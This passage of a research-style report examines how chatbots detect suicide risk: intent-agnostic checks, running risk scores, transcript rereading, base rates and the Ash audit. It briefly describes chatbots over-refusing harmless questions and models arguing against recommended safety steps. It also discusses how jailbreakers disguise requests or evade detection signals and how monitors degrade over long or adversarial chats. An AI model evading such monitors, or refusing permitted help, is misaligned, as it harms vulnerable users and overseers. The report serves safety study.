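If distressed users and deliberate jailbreakers are equally likely to write a text, the ratio of those likelihoods is 1, and reading the text doesn't change the odds that its writer is one or the other. If 90 out of 100 people who send a certain series of messages are testing the chatbot and 10 are in crisis, a check that assumes the most likely motive would treat all 100 as testers. It would be right 90% of the time but would misclassify all 10 people who needed help.

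The simulated users in MIRROR-Eval and SAFE-Teen are useful only if they write like real people in distress, so testers work hard to make their messages realistic. A chatbot that relaxed its safeguards whenever a conversation looked like a test would eventually relax them for someone in real distress.

However, two long conversations are never identical, so the strict version of the argument applies mainly to short exchanges. For longer ones, the argument needs a weaker premise, that the texts are often too similar for a check to separate them reliably. Finding out how often that is true would take data that the lawsuits and simulations can't provide.

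A second argument holds however often the texts match, because users choose what to write. If a chatbot gives dangerous details to novelists, anyone who claims to be a novelist can get them, including a person in crisis. The same applies to researchers, nurses and worried parents. A company could verify some of these claims outside the chat, for example by giving a hospital its own version of the product, but in an ordinary conversation anyone can make them.

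The check should therefore assess how a reply could affect the most vulnerable person who might plausibly have sent those messages. OpenAI's safe completions follow a related principle when they replace a dangerous detail with a general answer. This caution gives some people with good reasons for asking less than they need. A crime writer can usually work round a missing detail, but a volunteer training for a crisis line may need to discuss suicide frankly and in depth.

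### Whether motives leave traces in the text

One objection is that motives do show in what people write. Someone who sends six versions of one request in four minutes is behaving differently from someone who describes a bad week. A good classifier could learn such differences, and ignoring them seems wasteful.

To illustrate how much this would help, suppose 1,000 conversations end in a dangerous request, 800 from deliberate jailbreakers and 200 from people in distress. Suppose also that rapid rewording occurs in 60% of the deliberate group's conversations and 15% of the distressed group's.

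| | Deliberate jailbreakers | Distressed users |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 800 | 200 |
| Rapid rewording | 480 | 30 |
| No rapid rewording | 320 | 170 |

About 94% of the conversations with rapid rewording come from deliberate jailbreakers, so the sign is quite informative. But a safeguard that acted only on this sign would miss 170 of the 200 people in distress (85%), and a company that banned everyone who showed it would also ban the other 30. Missing people in distress is probably the more serious mistake in practice, since few of the documented cases involve clear evasion.

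The sign would also become less useful over time. Deliberate jailbreakers who learned about it could slow down and write more naturally. Distressed users wouldn't know to do this, so a growing share of the people flagged might be in distress.

The objection does show that a developer needn't discard evidence of manipulation. It can justify more caution, such as a second check on the next reply. But it is dangerous for a system to treat the absence of manipulation as a sign of safety, or its presence as proof that the user isn't in trouble. Luca Walker and Django Ellenhorn would both have shown signs of manipulation, and both were suicidal.

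### Whether the two need different responses

One could also reasonably object that a company should treat distressed users and deliberate jailbreakers differently once it has detected them. Someone collecting dangerous information to hurt others may deserve a ban, but a person in crisis needs care, and a ban could take away the only place where they had talked about the crisis. If the right responses differ, the company apparently has to work out which kind of user it is dealing with.

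A user's motive matters when deciding what to do about the account, but the chatbot has to reply within seconds, with little besides the conversation to go on. It can withhold the dangerous detail and ask whether the user is safe without knowing the motive. The question is a minor irritation to a deliberate jailbreaker, and a person in crisis may never have been asked it before.

A decision about the account can wait for better evidence. The company may be able to check whether the same person runs several accounts or has made similar requests on unrelated subjects, and a human reviewer can read more of the history. This evidence comes from outside the transcript of a single chat, so it may help distinguish two users even when their transcripts are identical.

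Mistaking a distressed user for a deliberate jailbreaker is also much more harmful than the reverse. If a chatbot asks a tester about their safety, the tester reads one unnecessary sentence. If a company bans a suicidal teenager for breaking its terms, it may cut him off at the worst moment. Alice Carrier's mother wants ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm, but ending a conversation because it has become dangerous is different from punishing the user for it.

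Offering care to every chatbot user also has drawbacks. A pathologist who gets a helpline number with every answer will soon stop noticing it. A check that ignores users' motives therefore still has to distinguish dangerous conversations from safe ones.

### Ignoring motives without ignoring danger

"Intent" has two meanings here. It can mean a user's reason for steering the conversation, such as curiosity, research or a wish to defeat the safeguards, or it can mean suicidal intent, which is one of the most important warning signs. An intent-agnostic check ignores only the first, because ignoring the second would defeat its purpose. The check should use every available sign of vulnerability, including the user's age, earlier statements about wanting to die and gradual withdrawal from other people.

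Schoene and Canca's proposal shows how the two meanings fit together. They call intent a crucial concept, but their proposal is consistent with an intent-agnostic check. They want the strongest protections to stay on once a user has disclosed a wish to hurt themselves, even if the user later offers an academic reason, since that reason doesn't withdraw the disclosure.

Adam's parents say he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts well before he claimed a creative purpose. A check that took this disclosure into account would have withheld the answer whether he was lying, writing a story or doing both. OpenAI and the family could still have disagreed about his motives, but those motives would not have determined the answer.

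A disclosure of distress can also be false, but this does little damage if it only makes the chatbot more careful. A tester who pretends to be suicidal gets a question about safety and no dangerous details. A false claim to be a doctor is riskier because it could make the chatbot less careful. Developers can therefore accept the first kind of claim without proof, but should want evidence from outside the conversation for the second.

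This works only if the chatbot can be careful without becoming more agreeable. Emotional disclosure can move a model away from its assistant character, and a chatbot that responded to every sign of despair with more warmth and less resistance would become easier for both honest and dishonest users to steer.

It is also unclear how long a chatbot should keep extra protections in place after a user discloses suicidal thoughts. Schoene and Canca ask what, if anything, should switch them off. A man who wrote about suicide after his divorce may be well two years later and need a straightforward answer about the side effects of a medicine. If the chatbot still treats him as a patient at risk, he has good reason to hide his feelings from it next time. But removing the protections too soon may mean the chatbot misses the return of his suicidal thoughts.

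## Detecting risk from the whole conversation

To keep protections on after a disclosure, a company needs to check more than the latest message. A trajectory-level check assesses how the conversation has developed. It can ignore the user's motives, because a run of increasingly hopeless messages is a warning sign whatever the reason for them.

Morrin makes the clinical case for such checks, arguing that judging a chatbot only by its final reply is like offering help with alcohol only to people who are already visibly jaundiced. By the time a reply is plainly unsafe, the person may have been getting worse for weeks. Some of the harm never produces an unsafe reply, because it consists of compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and a growing preoccupation with the chatbot. Morrin also cites research in which chatbots' expressions of empathy and talk of a "relationship" usually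 first appeared after the second turn and then escalated, so grading only the last reply would miss where they began.

Psychotherapy researchers study how conversations change by looking for sudden shifts between sessions and for moments when a therapist repairs a misunderstanding or lets it pass. Morrin suggests that chatbot researchers do the same, and also count the turns before the first serious warning sign. The proposal mainly concerns testing, but a live chatbot could use the same measurements to offer crisis resources earlier.

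A company could check for risk during a conversation by having a model reread the transcript at intervals, keeping a running score of warning signs, or carrying a short summary from one chat into the next. It could also combine these methods.

### Rereading the transcript

In this design, a separate model is given the conversation in a fresh prompt and asked a question, such as whether the user may be at risk of suicide. The chatbot has to continue the conversation and tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies, while the second model only has to answer the question. In the invented case of the man who wanted to thank his sister, the second model's prompt would include the lost job, the savings account, the dog and the sudden calm together.

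Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, wrote eight stories in which a user's risk of suicide rose over five messages. They gave each story to ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in three ways. In the first, the chatbot received only the user's most recent message. In the second, it received all the user's messages so far in a new chat, with an instruction to consider everything. The third was an ordinary conversation. Human raters then checked whether the chatbot had directed the user to suitable help by the message that experts considered the latest acceptable point.

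| What the chatbot received | Suitable help in time | Suitable help by the third message |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 10 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| All the user's messages, in a new chat | 21 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Ordinary conversation | 12 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The chatbots did little better with the ordinary conversation than with the latest message alone, even though the ordinary conversation contained every message in the reread version. Having the earlier messages in the context window was evidently not enough for the chatbots to use them well.

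The effect of rereading varied widely between chatbots. Doubao helped in time in seven more of its eight conversations with rereading than in ordinary chats, Gemini in three more and ChatGPT in one fewer. Liu and colleagues also note that the reread version differed from the ordinary chats in several ways at once. The instruction to consider everything might explain much of the gain. If so, a company could get that gain more easily by adding a similar instruction to ordinary chats.

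Rereading also produced more false alarms. The team wrote four more stories about people in severe distress who were not suicidal. The chatbots wrongly identified a risk of suicide in 13 of 60 replies after rereading, 11 of 60 in ordinary conversation and 7 of 60 when they received only the latest message.

A conversation of five hundred messages may be harder to reread than one of five. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, at different depths in therapy transcripts and synthetic ones. They asked 49 models and eight clinicians to classify each statement. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of suicidal statements that were flagged with the share of flagged statements that were suicidal. A perfect score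 is 1.

Models from every family did worse the later the statement appeared in the transcript, up to 200 speaker turns. Larger and newer models did better overall but still declined. The clinicians averaged 0.86 at both the beginning and the 200th turn, but eight of the nine proprietary models still outperformed them at 200 turns.

The researchers tested the 12 best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns and found that accuracy depended on the content of the preceding conversation, not just its length. The models lost the most accuracy after adversarial text. Repeating the instructions typically recovered 89% of the lost accuracy in therapy transcripts, but it recovered only 38% in an adversarial condition. A company that has a model reread long chats should therefore at least repeat the question after the transcript.

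This experiment supports the view that safeguards weaken partly because of what a conversation contains. But the models had to classify a particular statement, which is easier than noticing that a closed savings account and a rehomed dog together suggest risk. The results are therefore little evidence of how well a model combines scattered signs across 1,500 turns.

A company also has to decide whether to include the chatbot's replies when it checks a conversation for risk. Liu and colleagues left them out, which stops an earlier complacent reply from influencing the new assessment. But a check that receives only the user's messages can't detect that the chatbot has stopped mentioning help or begun agreeing that things are hopeless. To catch an unintentional jailbreak, the company needs to examine both sides of the conversation, perhaps in separate passes.

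The computation needed for rereading grows quickly, because each pass covers everything that came before. Adam Raine's parents say he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged 650 messages a day. If each message were 100 tokens long, a model that reread the day's conversation after every message would process about 21 million tokens. Rereading after every tenth message would cut that to about 2.1 million, but an alarm could come nine messages late. Scoring each message once would take only 65,000. Reusing earlier computation can narrow the gap, but the company still has to balance computation against delay.

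### Keeping a running score

A running score avoids rereading by storing a single number that each new message raises or lowers. Factories have long used the same method, called a cumulative sum, to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. The rule is:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + r_t − k)

Here r_t is the risk rating of message t, from 0 to 1, and k is the amount of risk that counts as ordinary. The score S_t is the previous score plus r_t − k. It never falls below zero, so months of cheerful messages can't offset the risk in a later crisis.

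Suppose a user's five messages are rated 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, k is 0.3, and the company sets the alarm level at 0.6.

| Message | Rating r | Calculation | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 | 0.8 |

The running score passes the alarm level at the fifth message. A filter that acted on any single message rated 0.7 or more would never fire. An alarm level of 0.4 would flag this user one message earlier, but it would also flag more people who were just having a bad evening.

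A company would need to run the single-message filter alongside the running score. A first message rated 0.8 would raise the running score only to 0.5, so a user who opened with a clear statement of intent wouldn't trigger its alarm.

In a long conversation, the choice of k matters even more than the alarm level. Someone whose messages always rate 0.35 adds 0.05 to the total each time and passes 0.6 at the thirteenth message, while someone whose messages always rate 0.25 never leaves zero. Two people who describe the same chronic depression slightly differently could therefore get opposite results.

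Detection depends on the ratings, and some existing tools rate severity poorly. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested OpenAI's moderation tool, which developers can use to score text for self-harm. A psychiatrist had sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels: no personal risk, suicidal thoughts, signs of preparation, and an attempt or immediate danger. The tool separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 score of 0.86. But its average F1 across all four levels was only 0.395, compared with 0.562 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model given instructions written by the psychiatrist.

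The moderation tool's main error was rating too many posts as the most severe. In one setting, it gave the top rating to 69 of the 123 posts about preparation and 21 of the 54 that expressed suicidal thoughts. A running score based on such ratings would jump to the alarm level at the first dark remark and miss the gradual build-up it is meant to measure.

The comparison somewhat favours Claude, because the same psychiatrist wrote the rating scale, labelled the posts and wrote the instructions, and because OpenAI designed its tool to flag content, not to grade clinical severity. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge both points. Asking Claude to reason step by step helped on short statements but made it worse on these long posts, so a company can't assume that a more elaborate check will be more accurate.

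The best method in this study was also among the cheapest, at $1.05 per thousand posts, and took about half a second per post. The cost is trivial for one user, but a service would pay about a million dollars to score a billion messages, most of them about ordinary topics such as recipes and homework.

Adding up ratings also fails when each message looks harmless on its own. The man's messages before the thank-you letter might all rate close to zero, which would leave the total close to zero too. To detect the risk, the rating model would have to receive some of the earlier conversation with each message, which brings back some of the rereading.

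Mishra and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, propose a more elaborate score that combines three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its stated purpose, how much sensitive information the chatbot has disclosed, and whether the chatbot is refusing or hedging less often than before. Their evidence comes from synthetic simulations, and they focus mainly on deliberate misuse and business software.

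The decline in refusals is the most useful of these signals for distressed users, because it measures the chatbot's behaviour. If the chatbot urged caution in four of its first six replies and in none of the next six, its behaviour has changed, whatever the user intended. This signal is no use with a companion character that never refused anything. Movement away from the stated purpose is a weaker sign, since people who start with geometry and go on to talk about loneliness are usually in no danger.

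Mishra and Naik calculate the decline over a window of six turns and show that this method needs at least one full window to detect a change. A shorter window would raise the alarm sooner, but a single cautious reply would then have a large effect on the result. The running score has no fixed window, but the company still has to trade speed against stability when it sets k and the alarm level.

### How a score should fall again

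A score that never fell would eventually flag almost everyone who used a chatbot for long enough. Under the simple rule above, though, the score falls too quickly. It drops by 0.3 with every message rated zero, so three questions about football bring a score of 0.8 back to zero. A woman who mentions suicide and then asks about train times would count as safe before she had closed the app.

One remedy is to let the score fall with time instead of with messages, so that changing the subject doesn't clear it. Another is to set a minimum score after an explicit disclosure, for example 0.4 for a month. A later ambiguous message would then need to add much less to trigger an alarm. The right period is unknown and probably differs between somebody who had a passing thought and somebody who described a plan.

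Reassurance from the user is difficult to score. If "I was only joking" lowers the risk score, people who want to avoid questions will soon learn to write it, but if it never does, someone who really was joking stays under suspicion. A specific answer, such as "my sister is staying for the weekend", is better evidence than a bare denial, but a chatbot can't verify either.

According to Stamatis and colleagues, who tested the therapy chatbot Ash alongside general-purpose models, a confirmed suicide risk puts Ash into a "risk mitigation mode" with closer monitoring of its replies. The mode lasts for up to five turns or until the session ends, whichever comes first. This short limit prevents one remark from affecting a whole conversation, but it suits a brief crisis better than one that returns the next night.

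### Carrying a summary into the next chat

Rereading the transcript or keeping a running score can't catch signs of danger from earlier chats if the check starts over with each new one. OpenAI's safety summaries address this by giving the model a temporary note about those signs. Mental health experts advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation to include and how long the model should use the note.

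OpenAI reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others in tests that spread the warning signs over several chats. The company again did not publish the starting rates. If 39% is a relative increase, the model failed in at least 28% of the deliberately difficult suicide and self-harm cases before the improvement.

OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a note is harder to correct than an error in a reply. If a note records that a user has planned his death when he was actually writing a play, the next chat won't contain the scene that would show the mistake.

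A summary can also omit details that become important later. The model writing it may not recognise a closed savings account as relevant until a week later, when other signs appear. Storing entire chats would avoid this but would keep far more private information, including from the great majority of users, who are in no danger. OpenAI's narrow, temporary notes are a reasonable compromise, though they depend on a person or system having already noticed the danger.

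### How late the signs appear

None of these designs can detect what a person hasn't yet expressed. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied how much of a conversation a model needs to recognise danger. Its dataset contains 13,312 extracts, averaging about 19 messages each, built from 258,228 messages in 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. Models received the first 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or all of an extract and had to assign one of six risk levels.

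Models could recognise harmless extracts from the first 30%, but needed more to identify depression and suicidal thoughts. Extracts about suicide attempts, among the most serious, were hard to recognise until the model had received most of the conversation. A single check near the beginning would have missed many of the people it was most important to find.

The method probably exaggerates the delay. The researchers built each extract by starting from a suspicious message and adding the messages around it, so the first 30% of an extract often won't have included the suspicious message. But they did this for every risk level, so it can't easily explain why suicide attempts were harder to recognise early than suicidal thoughts.

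Context also helped the best models only a little. In a version of the test with a few worked examples, GPT-5's F1 fell from 72.0 to 69.2 out of 100 when it received only the suspicious message, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 76.4 to 73.4. In most cases, then, that message already contained much of the evidence. But context can reverse a message's meaning. When one group member wrote about dying, a friend's reply showed that the person had just lost a game. Another member, who was in serious danger, wrote only about leaving.

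In these group chats, friends and strangers who had joined to talk about suicide answered one another. A person alone with a chatbot may reveal more because nobody else is there, or may take longer to mention suicide. The study supports checking for risk repeatedly but doesn't show how often.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users in a week and 1,500 of them are at risk. This matches OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that a check has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the people at risk, and 99% specificity, meaning it leaves 99% of the others unflagged. These accuracy figures are hypothetical.

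| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, about 12%, are correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the check would need a specificity of about 99.86%. With a billion users, the check in the table would produce more than 11 million flags a week, which no team of reviewers could read.

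A second check on the flagged conversations would reduce false alarms. If it kept 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, 1,215 real cases and about 499 false ones would remain, so about 71% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two checks together would miss 285 people instead of 150. The calculation also assumes the two checks make different mistakes, which is optimistic when both use the same text.

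Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If each pass had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe user and the passes were independent, 65 passes in a day would have a 48% chance of flagging that user at least once. Successive passes cover mostly the same text, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, a company can't assume that accuracy measured on complete conversations will hold for a check that runs every ten messages.

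The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers, because a gentle question about safety does a user little harm but a call to the police can do serious harm.

### What the Ash audit measured

To test detection on real users, Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 conversations with Ash. Its maker, Slingshot AI, ran the audit with researchers from Northwestern and New York universities, and four of the six authors work for the company. Half the conversations were from September 2025 and half from December, all with users who had agreed to share their data for research.

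Ash has two layers of protection. The conversational model can recognise danger and offer crisis resources, while a separate classifier monitors the user's messages. In the classifier, a fast model that compares the meaning of texts flags anything possibly relevant, then a slower language model confirms or rejects the flag. This keeps costs down because the slower model examines only a small share of the messages.

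For the audit, Stamatis and colleagues used a model to assess each finished conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed the conversations that the model flagged but the classifier had not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
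| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The classifier therefore missed 80 real cases, and the conversational model offered crisis resources in 77 of them, which is good evidence for having more than one layer. The other three involved self-harm. In one case, a user invented a private code for self-harm, explained it, and later used only the code. The classifier missed the coded messages, but the conversational model understood them from the earlier explanation.

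The classifier alone looks worse in the audit. If all 456 of its detections among the judge's flags were genuine, it missed 15% of the genuine cases, and the share would be higher if some of those detections were false, as is probable. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1%. If that rate held for all 20,000, there would have been about 200 real cases, and the classifier would have missed 40% of them. Six cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the true share could well be far above 15%.

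The clinicians reviewed the random sample without knowing the judge's verdicts, so it also served as a test of the judge. The judge flagged all six real cases and five others, so 55% of its flags were correct. Its specificity was 99.2% and its sensitivity was 100%, but with only six real cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

The same judge's flags would be much less reliable on a general chatbot. If 0.15% of users were at risk instead of 1%, a specificity of 99.2% would produce about 8,000 false alarms per million users, and only about 16% of flags would be correct even if the judge caught every user at risk. The comparison is rough, because the 1% is the share of conversations with any sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, while the 0.15% is the share of users with signs of planning. Still, it shows that a check's usefulness depends heavily on who uses the product.

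In September, the team sent a conversation to clinicians if the judge flagged it in at least one of four runs. By December, the team required three flags because the earlier rule had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. The stricter rule probably lost little, since none of the 318 September conversations flagged only once or twice turned out to be a real case without crisis resources. But a company that raised its threshold without checking the discarded cases might not find out that it was missing real ones.

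The audit counted a conversation as a success if the user received crisis resources, but ChatGPT gave Adam Raine many such referrals in the same chats as harmful replies. The judge also assessed finished conversations, so its accuracy doesn't show how early a live check would have detected the risk.

A broader rubric can address the first of these. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and an AI judge graded 90 simulated conversations on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, stayed supportive and respected its limits as an AI. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the AI judge and the clinicians' consensus, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

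Model judges can therefore apply a detailed rubric to a whole conversation about as consistently as clinicians can, at least over 20 turns. But the clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric, and they had mixed views on how realistic the simulated users were. The agreement may not hold for real conversations that last months.

### What companies run on live conversations

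OpenAI relies heavily on training ChatGPT itself to connect signs of risk within a conversation. In the company's internal tests, users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without safety summaries, so the summaries don't seem to make everyday chats worse.

Outside testing offers some support for this approach. Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT in July and August 2026, after OpenAI had announced this training. Of their three chatbots, only ChatGPT did as well in ordinary conversation as when it reread the messages. With only eight short stories, the study can't show that the training was the reason. The approach also relies on the same model to notice the problem, even though the conversation may be steering it.

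Anthropic also uses a detector that works independently of Claude's replies to trigger Claude.ai's crisis banner. In its account of how it protects users, Anthropic gives detailed scores for the replies but not the detector's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't do the base-rate calculation for the detector.

According to Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm, staff can also assess concerns that its detector doesn't raise, through reports from users or referrals from third parties. They consider how specific and immediate the danger is. Referrals could help when a relative notices something that never appeared in the chat.

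These safeguards cover eating disorders less well. In an announcement about research grants, Anthropic gives the example of diet and exercise advice that is reasonable for most people but harmful to someone with a history of disordered eating. It adds that the need for caution may become clear only over a long conversation. But its detector is designed for suicide and self-harm, and OpenAI's summaries don't cover eating disorders either. The invented student who kept asking for lighter lunches would therefore depend entirely on the chatbot's own judgement.

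A California law may push companies to disclose more. Krishnan and colleagues note that the law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation and to report annually to the state from July 2027. But a company could satisfy the wording with a filter that checks each message separately, since measuring suicidal thoughts doesn't necessarily mean tracking how they develop.

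### What a transcript can't reveal

Morrin supports judging whole conversations but warns that analysing text, however much of it there is, cannot reliably reveal a person's mental state, since an agitated person and a calm one can write nearly the same message. Someone whose writing is disorganised and strange may be no danger to anyone. Morrin therefore wants researchers to study the person as well as the text.

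After a short conversation, researchers could ask participants how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Later, they could ask how the participants slept and what they did. For instance, if agitation rose whenever a chatbot agreed with a hopeless claim, a running score could give that pattern more weight.

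Companies already have data on when and how much a user writes. They can tell when someone writes at four in the morning for the tenth night in a row, or goes from a few dozen messages a day to several hundred. These patterns relate directly to the lost sleep and compulsive use that Morrin describes, and a user who hides his feelings may not think to hide his hours or message count. But the patterns are also common among night-shift workers and students before exams, so a company that used them alone would get many false alarms.

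Morrin's warning also applies to the accuracy figures. In the audit of Ash, a case counted as real if clinicians found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in the text. Krishnan and colleagues say their results measure agreement with a psychiatrist's reading of a post, not the risk of suicide. If someone was about to die by suicide but wrote nothing to suggest it, both studies would count the check as correct for not flagging them.

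## What a chatbot should do once risk is detected

A check on the text of a conversation will sometimes be wrong about the user, so the chatbot's response to detected risk has to make sense even if the user turns out to be safe. The table lists the main options from mildest to strongest.

| Response | What the system needs to know | Cost to a user who was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about suicide | That the messages could point to danger | An awkward question |
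| Withhold dangerous detail but keep talking | How someone could misuse the detail | A less complete answer |
| Show crisis contacts | That risk is plausible, and the user's country | Clutter, and less attention to later notices |
| Switch to another model | That the subject has become sensitive | A slower reply or a change of tone |
| Suggest a break | How long the session has lasted | An interruption |
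| Alert a trusted contact or parent | That the danger is serious, and whom to tell | Exposure to somebody they know |
| Hand over to a person | That the danger is serious, and who is free to respond | A conversation with a stranger |
| End the chat | That continuing would do more harm than stopping | Loss of the conversation |
| Call emergency services | That the danger is immediate, and where the user is | A police visit, and possibly a hospital stay |

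### Staying in the conversation

Asking about suicide is the easiest response to justify, because the chatbot doesn't have to decide whether someone is suicidal first. QPR (question, persuade, refer), a method used by some crisis lines, also trains members of the public to ask about suicide and steer people towards help. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether a chatbot could do the same. It would then have asked the man who wanted to thank his sister about suicide before writing his letter.

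Chatbots often fail to clarify whether a user is suicidal or unsafe. An AI judge found this failure in 45 of the 90 simulated conversations that Bentley and colleagues used, which involved GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

Withholding dangerous detail has a good clinical basis. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who has had suicidal thoughts herself. Whiteside counts reducing access to a person's preferred method among the most effective ways of preventing suicide, and wants chatbots to block that access every time. This doesn't establish that withholding information works as well as removing the physical means, but other users lose little when dangerous detail is withheld. OpenAI's safe completions follow this approach of withholding detail.

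A chatbot can also withhold too much. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a 2025 RAND study in which Gemini would not say how many Americans die by suicide each year. ChatGPT declined to name the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts, which is the kind of question a worried friend might ask.

Most big chatbots show crisis contacts, but a phone number is only part of a good reply. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors had written the user's messages. Each conversation had its own list of criteria for a good reply, weighted by importance, and a model's score was the share of the total weight it earned. The median model scored 71.4% and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%.

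| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the recommended resource steps 35.3% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because in 94.5% of the 200 such conversations the team examined, the model pointed the user to some kind of human help. This help was often described in general terms, where the clinicians wanted a particular service or safety step. The 8% of cases in which the model offered nothing adequate to the danger are more worrying.

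The models also scored about the same whether the user was planning to harm themselves (70.0%) or already acting on it (71.9%). Whiteside argues that a reply should depend on urgency. For someone in acute danger, she suggests focusing on the next ten minutes and connecting them to the 988 line, while a person whose thoughts come and go needs a less directive reply.

Longer replies scored higher, partly because they had room to meet more criteria. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and fell to seventh place when the team adjusted for length. Whiteside describes suicidal thinking as a kind of tunnel vision that makes problem-solving hard. Someone in that state may take in very little of a 747-word answer, however complete it is.

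Training might close some of these gaps without making the models more capable. Rein and colleagues showed models pairs of replies, one of which met a criterion that the model's own reply had missed. In cases accounting for 85% of the weight lost on missed criteria, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when told what it was, but didn't choose that reply when asked which message to send. Some models produced arguments for leaving out the step the criterion called for. The clinicians might disagree, but the test doesn't show which judgement would help a real person more.

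### Switching models and suggesting breaks

OpenAI sends sensitive messages to a reasoning model, which requires only a rough guess about the subject. The new model continues the same conversation, so it has to overcome whatever the old one wrote. Anthropic tested models on taking over older conversations and found that some manage this much better than others. Switching is therefore useful only if the replacement has been shown to change a conversation's direction. Activation capping would correct the original model instead, but its developers tried it on only two emotional conversations.

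ChatGPT has suggested breaks during very long sessions since at least August 2025. A chatbot can suggest a break without judging the user's state, and the break could interrupt the compulsive use and sleep loss that Morrin describes. Nobody seems to have shown that these suggestions protect people in crisis. They probably make most sense before a crisis, since someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may feel dismissed by one. Morrin also warns that frequent interruptions could drive users away.

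### Bringing in another person

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Trusted Contact, the most developed alert for adult users. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Human reviewers aim to decide within an hour whether the concern is serious. If they agree that it is, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. The message contains no details or transcripts from the chat.

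This design gives users a good deal of control, since they choose the contact, get a warning and can remove the contact at any time. But it reaches only people who have planned for a crisis. Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, might never have named a contact. For teenagers, OpenAI sends alerts to parents who have linked their accounts, so the decision depends less on the teenager.

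OpenAI cites evidence that social connection protects against suicide. This makes it plausible that the notification feature helps, but it doesn't show that an automated message leads to a helpful conversation. A brother might call at once and listen, or he might panic, so the notification links to guidance.

A direct handover to a trained person would avoid relying on relatives. In what clinicians call a warm handoff, one provider personally connects a patient to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression or anxiety, but those patients were already in a clinic, where their provider had a colleague nearby. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no major AI company that handed suicidal users directly to human support. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it was exploring a network of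 therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT.

Spring Health, an American mental health company, has a chatbot that passes members at risk to a licensed clinician at any hour, according to Mathew in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*. Spring Health already employs clinicians and knows who its members are, whereas a general chatbot with a billion users would need an enormous staff to handle such handovers. Whiteside proposes that AI companies provide part of that capacity by funding crisis services such as 988.

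### Ending the chat

According to Saltz and Leibowicz's summary of Google's guidelines, Gemini should show crisis resources and stop there when a message very probably concerns suicide or self-harm. This reliably prevents a bad reply, but it also cuts the user off when they have just disclosed the most.

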